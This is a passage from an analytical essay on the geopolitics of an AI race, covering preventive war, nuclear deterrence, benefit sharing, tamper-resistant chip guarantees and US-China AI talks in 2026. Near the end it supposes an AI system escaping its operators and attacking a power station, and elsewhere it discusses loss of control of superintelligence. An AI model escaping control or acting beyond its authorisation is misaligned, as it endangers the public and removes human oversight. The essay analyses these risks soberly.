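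Rendall and colleagues doubt that a preventive war is likely soon. Superintelligence is still hypothetical, and many policymakers will dismiss it as science fiction. Citing Burdette and Demelash among others, the researchers find it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something that looks harmless. They think the danger would be greatest if a rival's AI were clearly improving itself at an accelerating rate. A government might then take the kind of risk the United States took over Cuba. Alarm could therefore come suddenly, when little time is left to negotiate.

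It is also unclear what an attack would achieve. Cyberattacks might not do enough damage, and a country with bombed data centres would still have its engineers and probably copies of its models. An attack that delayed a rival by only a year would be worth much less than one that ended the rivalry, unless the attacker expected to take the lead during that year. The later version of the RAND study, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, refers to preventive military action instead of preventive war, a term that could include sabotage and limited strikes.

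The leader may also be tempted to use its advantage at once if spies can steal its models or rivals can copy them within months, because it then has less to gain from waiting. Copeland attributed a similar motive to declining powers. So the rapid spread of technology could make a temporary lead more dangerous, even though it makes a permanent lead less likely.

In the meantime, both sides could fight over Taiwan, because it makes a large share of the world's advanced chips. Rendall and colleagues think an AI race would make a crisis there more likely to turn into war.

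Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), in which each power would deter the others from a bid for dominance by threatening to sabotage their AI projects. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* objects to great powers threatening to attack each other, and recommends mutual restraint, assurance and resilience. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy*, put resilience first. A country that expects to survive a rival's breakthrough has less reason to attack before it happens. MAIM also requires each government to know how close its rivals are to success, which it may be unable to find out.

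A lagging country that decides not to attack can still speed up its AI development by skimping on safety. Rendall and colleagues consider this the gravest danger, because every country would suffer if people lost control of superintelligence. That shared risk could also make cooperation easier. In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) adds risks such as misuse and loss of control to a game between rivals, and concludes that these risks could create conditions for cooperation on limiting the technology's spread.

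Rendall and colleagues also question whether China is racing at all. They cite Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh's conclusion that people tied to the United States built and promoted almost all of the narrative that China is racing to superintelligence. China could still start racing if American officials acted on that narrative. Rendall and colleagues add that the United States has repeatedly loosened its chip controls, which suggests it has not raced consistently either.

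### Whether nuclear deterrence would survive

Much of this fear rests on the idea that superintelligence would let its owner disarm everyone else. AI might find submarines and mobile missile launchers, or run a missile defence that nothing could get through. The Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* quotes a report that compares sole possession of superintelligence to the conquistadors' advantage over the Aztecs. The conquistadors' own advantage was smaller than this suggests, because Cortés also had tens of thousands of local allies and a smallpox epidemic weakened the Aztecs.

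According to Rendall and colleagues, Fearon argues that countermeasures could defeat any attempt to neutralise a nuclear arsenal, and that even superintelligence would struggle to overcome them. The argument is in his chapter "One does not simply dismiss the nuclear revolution", in Perry World House and RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025).

The odds favour the defender, because a single surviving submarine can carry enough warheads to destroy many cities. If a country has ten submarines at sea and an attacker has a 90 percent chance of destroying each one before it can fire, the attacker has only about a 35 percent chance of destroying all ten. Even at 99 percent, there is nearly a one in ten chance that at least one submarine survives. However, these figures assume that each submarine's fate is independent of the others, and one breakthrough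 in sensors could expose the whole fleet at once.

Fearon also points out that even a brilliant idea has to go through procurement and production. A superintelligence might quickly design a perfect missile defence, but a state would still have to spend years building thousands of interceptors, probably in view of its rival's satellites. The rival could use that time to build more missiles, hide them better or negotiate. The construction time would slow the shift in power even if the defence eventually worked.

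Rendall and colleagues argue that people may be no better at foreseeing what superintelligence could do than gorillas are at foreseeing what people could do to them. Fearon asks how anyone can usefully define something that, by hypothesis, nobody can yet conceive of. Rendall and colleagues answer that a threat can be hard to conceive of without being improbable. That is a fair point about probability, but it does little to help a government decide which weapons to fear.

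LawAI argues that nuclear deterrence matters more than AGI itself. The winner of the AGI race will not rule the world if deterrence survives, but the world will become much more dangerous if it fails, whoever wins. Fearon's view therefore reduces both the expected gain from winning and the motive for a preventive attack, but only if governments share it. Rendall and colleagues warn that even an unfounded fear of a disarming strike could make states quick to fire in a crisis.

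Weaker nuclear powers may worry most about whether they could strike back after an attack. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* argues that countries confident in this ability have less reason to take dangerous risks with AI in their nuclear forces. A country losing that confidence might let a machine decide when to launch. The Soviet Union came close to this with its "dead hand" system, built to allow retaliation after an attack had killed its leaders.

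Fearon's argument is much less reassuring for countries without nuclear weapons. A country with a runaway lead that could not conquer China or Russia might still be able to coerce Brazil or Indonesia. Some non-nuclear countries might then want nuclear weapons of their own.

### Whether abundance makes compromise cheap

Some writers expect AI to make conflict less attractive by making everyone much richer. MacAskill and Moorhouse think it could provide a standard of living that today's billionaires would envy. In *Paretotopian Goal Alignment* (2024), the engineer Eric Drexler argues that when AI can greatly expand total resources, every party can gain more by cooperating than by fighting over their shares. On this reasoning, a country that is already a hundred times richer should not risk everything to become two hundred times richer.

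Suppose two countries have 50 units of wealth each, and each government values every doubling of its wealth equally. Without AI, a war leaves the winner with 75 and the loser with 25. AI then multiplies total wealth by 100. The last column shows the probability of winning above which a country prefers war to peace.

| Situation | Wealth in peace | Wealth after winning | Wealth after losing | Chance of winning needed |
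|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI growth | 50 | 75 | 25 | 63% |
| Hundredfold growth, loser shares in it | 5,000 | 7,500 | 2,500 | 63% |
| Hundredfold growth, loser shut out of it | 5,000 | 9,975 | 25 | 88% |

Abundance makes no difference in the second row. An extra dollar is worth less to a rich country, but an extra tenth of the world's wealth now amounts to a hundred times as many dollars, and the two effects cancel out. Peace becomes more attractive only in the third row, where the loser misses the boom. The hopeful argument is stronger if people stop wanting more wealth once they have enough, because then even a modest loss of life would outweigh a larger share of the world's wealth.

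The factor in the third row can also have the opposite effect. If a rival could shut a country out of the boom without a war, by withholding chips or models, the country would lose nearly everything it hoped to gain by falling behind. The larger the boom, the stronger the country's motive to attack before it was shut out.

Some goods stay scarce however rich the world becomes. In a forthcoming article, "The Mirage of Abundance", the philosopher Jens Jørund Tyssedal argues that AI cannot end scarcity. Status is one example, since only one state can be the most powerful. Land is another, since growth would not create a second Taiwan. Security depends on relative strength, so two rivals that both grew a hundred times richer could buy a hundred times as many drones and be no safer. Growth could also create new prizes, and MacAskill and Moorhouse themselves warn of races to seize resources in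 space.

Money can still help settle disputes over scarce things. A very rich government could generously compensate people who had to move, or pay for patrols along a shared border. Money is less useful when each side thinks the disputed land or rank would help it win the next war. If Fearon is right that nuclear deterrence would survive, governments can worry less about relative gains, and the argument from abundance becomes stronger. If he is wrong, the extra wealth could pay for a decisive weapon.

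### Countries left behind

Poorer countries have some influence over richer ones because richer countries want their workers, customers and raw materials. Suppose trade between a leading country and a poorer one is worth 30 to each. If the poorer country threatens to end the trade, both stand to lose the same amount. Now suppose AI lets the leader make the same goods at home, while the poorer country comes to rely on the leader's AI for its hospitals and tax office. The trade might then be worth 3 to the leader and 40 to the poorer country. Nobody would believe the poorer country's threat, because it would lose 40 to deprive the leader of 3. The leader could threaten to end the trade with little to lose, much as the United States could threaten the pound in 1956.

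Some countries would keep their influence because they supply what AI needs. Data centres need electricity and copper, and China's restrictions on rare earths in 2025 showed how much damage a single supplier can do. Many poor countries also have growing populations and incomes. In *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, Dennis, Manning and colleagues (2025) list this growth as a reason for markets to bring AI to them anyway. That reason weakens if AI replaces these countries' exports and their incomes stop rising as a result.

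Rich countries avoid conquest partly because soldiers are expensive. Machines could lower that cost, so a leader might still have reason to conquer a country whose workers it no longer needs. In the earlier example of occupation, if machines could police the territory for a twentieth of what soldiers cost, a rich occupier would go from losing money to breaking even in a poor country and making 1,300 dollars a year per inhabitant in a rich one. That would weaken Gartzke's case for peace among prosperous countries, though nuclear weapons, allies and public disgust could still prevent such wars.

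Small countries would probably do better with two leading powers than with one, because they could use each supplier's offer to seek better terms from the other. China is already offering an alternative. According to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026), Xi offered in July to help developing countries build their AI capabilities, and warned that unequal access could create "new historical injustices". He later proposed an open-source AI community for the BRICS countries. Dennis and colleagues report that Trump administration officials have also promoted American AI abroad to counter rivals' influence in emerging markets.

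A country might also have leverage because of the harm it could do. If safety depends on every country that can build dangerous AI choosing not to, the leading countries need each one's agreement and may pay for it. That would help a country with skilled engineers and a willingness to take risks much more than it would help Malawi.

### What leaders could share

Dennis and colleagues define benefit sharing as efforts to support and speed up international access to AI's economic and social benefits. Governments could share the resources for building AI, access to finished systems, or some of the money AI earns. Advocates want to reduce poverty, give countries more control over their own technology, or win support for a government's foreign policy. These aims can conflict, because a country leading in AI that wants influence may prefer to share things it can later withhold.

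| What the leader shares | How easily it can take it back | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Access to AI over the internet | At once | The recipient becomes dependent |
| Yearly payments | At the next budget | The leader's voters can end them |
| Shares in AI companies | Only by seizing them | The leader's courts control the claim |
| Chips | With difficulty | The recipient could use them for weapons |
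| Open-weight models | Never | Nobody can prevent misuse |

A leading country can coerce recipients by threatening to withdraw its gifts, but gifts it cannot withdraw may spread dangerous capabilities. Dennis and colleagues discuss both risks and recommend starting with low-risk projects such as basic digital infrastructure. These projects would help poor people sooner than a grand bargain would, but they would do little to reassure a military rival.

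Sharing may also be unnecessary if markets spread AI quickly on their own. If they don't, countries may find it impossible to agree on sharing. A leading country has the most reason to resist when AI is most valuable, which is also when other countries most need a share.

### Why a promise to share may not be believed

A leading country could try to prevent an attack by promising to share its gains later. That promise has the same commitment problem as the worked bargaining example, because it comes due when the leader no longer has to fear anyone. Rich countries were late in providing the climate finance they had promised, even though it was a tiny part of their income.

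Governments might find it easier to agree to share wealth from AI while they are unsure who will win the race to develop it. Suppose the winner would have 100 units of wealth and the loser 1, and a sharing agreement would give the winner 70 and the loser 31. A government that values each doubling of its wealth equally should accept the agreement unless it is more than about 91 percent sure of winning. MacAskill and Moorhouse similarly argue that countries need to work on agreements to share power before an intelligence explosion. Overconfidence could prevent an agreement, since two governments could each be 95 percent sure of winning. The agreement would also have to bind the winner after the race.

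Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, propose AI chips that could enforce rules agreed between countries. Each chip would sit in a tamper-resistant case with a second processor that could prove to outsiders how the chip had been used and block computations that broke the rules. Participating countries could change the rules only if all of them, or a large majority, signed the change electronically.

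Aarne and Petrie describe several kinds of balance-of-power guarantee, meant to stop any country from getting too far ahead. Governments could limit the computing power used to train a model or the total amount in data centres. Chips could block a new model from running until its developer had shared it with other countries, though this would probably need a trusted third party to hold the model. Or each bloc could have the power to switch off much of the other's AI computing. Aarne and Petrie don't expect blocs to use this veto regularly, but it would give lagging countries leverage to demand that a leader slow down or share its technology, with less violence than MAIM would involve.

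A country leading in AI would prefer to offer a sovereignty guarantee, a promise that its AI will not threaten other countries' independence or nuclear deterrents, because it could then keep its economic lead. But other countries would struggle to verify that promise, because a future weapon might work in a way that nobody had thought to forbid. By the time it appeared, the lagging countries would be too weak to renegotiate. Aarne and Petrie therefore expect lagging countries to press for a balance-of-power guarantee while they still have military and economic leverage.

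The scheme's strongest feature is that no government could abandon it suddenly. A country could leave by making chips without the second processor, but that would take long enough for others to react. Power would therefore shift more slowly, as a bargain between rivals requires.

The technical difficulties are serious. Each side would suspect the other of hiding a flaw in the design, as people have long suspected the American National Security Agency of doing with encryption standards. Aarne and Petrie suggest fitting two processors, one made by each bloc, and locking the chip if their outputs differ. Inspectors would also test a random sample of finished devices. Testing one in a thousand would give them a 63 percent chance of finding at least one device from a compromised batch of 1,000, and testing three in a thousand would raise that to 95 percent. But a thief might need only one compromised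 device to steal a powerful model, and sampling would almost certainly miss it.

Limits on hardware also weaken as software improves. Rendall and colleagues expect better algorithms will eventually let people build superintelligence on widely available machines. Chip guarantees might therefore maintain balance for some years, if governments agree to them before one country thinks it has already won.

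### Where diplomacy stands

The United States and China have so far agreed on much less. *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (CBS News, 2026) reports that the two leaders agreed to create the channel when they met in Washington in September 2026. The White House said that a new "Super Intelligence Dialogue," named after the Trump administration's preferred term for AI, would meet by November, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026).

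Expectations were low before the summit between Trump and Xi. KPBS's *When Trump and Xi meet they will discuss AI* (2026) describes American accusations that Chinese companies were stealing intellectual property from American models, and Chinese complaints about a "Cold War playbook". Experts from the two countries were talking more freely in unofficial "Track Two" meetings. Jack Shanahan, a retired American general, credits years of such meetings with preparing the 2024 agreement that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

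In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the new US-China AI dialogue was meant to protect both countries from AI risks and prevent misunderstandings. *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, quotes him as expecting the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. Each side would also be able to warn the other promptly about serious incidents. On 17 November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that public statements did not specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after a warning.

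Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen two days later. Bessent announced afterwards that they had agreed AI should not be autonomous in major military actions (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). The Chinese news agency Xinhua reported Xi's more general wish to keep AI under human control (quoted in Rediff, *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*, 2026). VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included the agreement. Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) reports that neither side has explained how it would work.

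An incident channel could prevent an accidental war. If an AI system escaped its operators and attacked a Chinese power station, a quick call from Washington might persuade Beijing that the attack was not deliberate. The Shenzhen understanding could reduce the danger of automated escalation, but it does not define "major", and an officer with thirty seconds to approve a machine's recommendation may add little judgement. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that without clear limits, commanders under pressure could come to rely on such recommendations.

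None of this addresses the commitment problem. The two governments have not agreed to limit how fast either develops AI, to share the gains or to let each other inspect data centres. In the week of the Shenzhen meeting, the United States further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those Chinese companies rent in other countries. Bessent said American laboratories had to keep their lead. At the same summit, Trump said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology, which seems to rule out guarantees like those Aarne and Petrie propose.

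Still, Trump and Xi have kept meeting. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, their Shenzhen meeting was their third of 2026, and they expect to hold a fourth at the G20 summit in Miami in December. Their trade truce runs out on 10 January 2027, so they will have to divide their attention between tariffs and AI.
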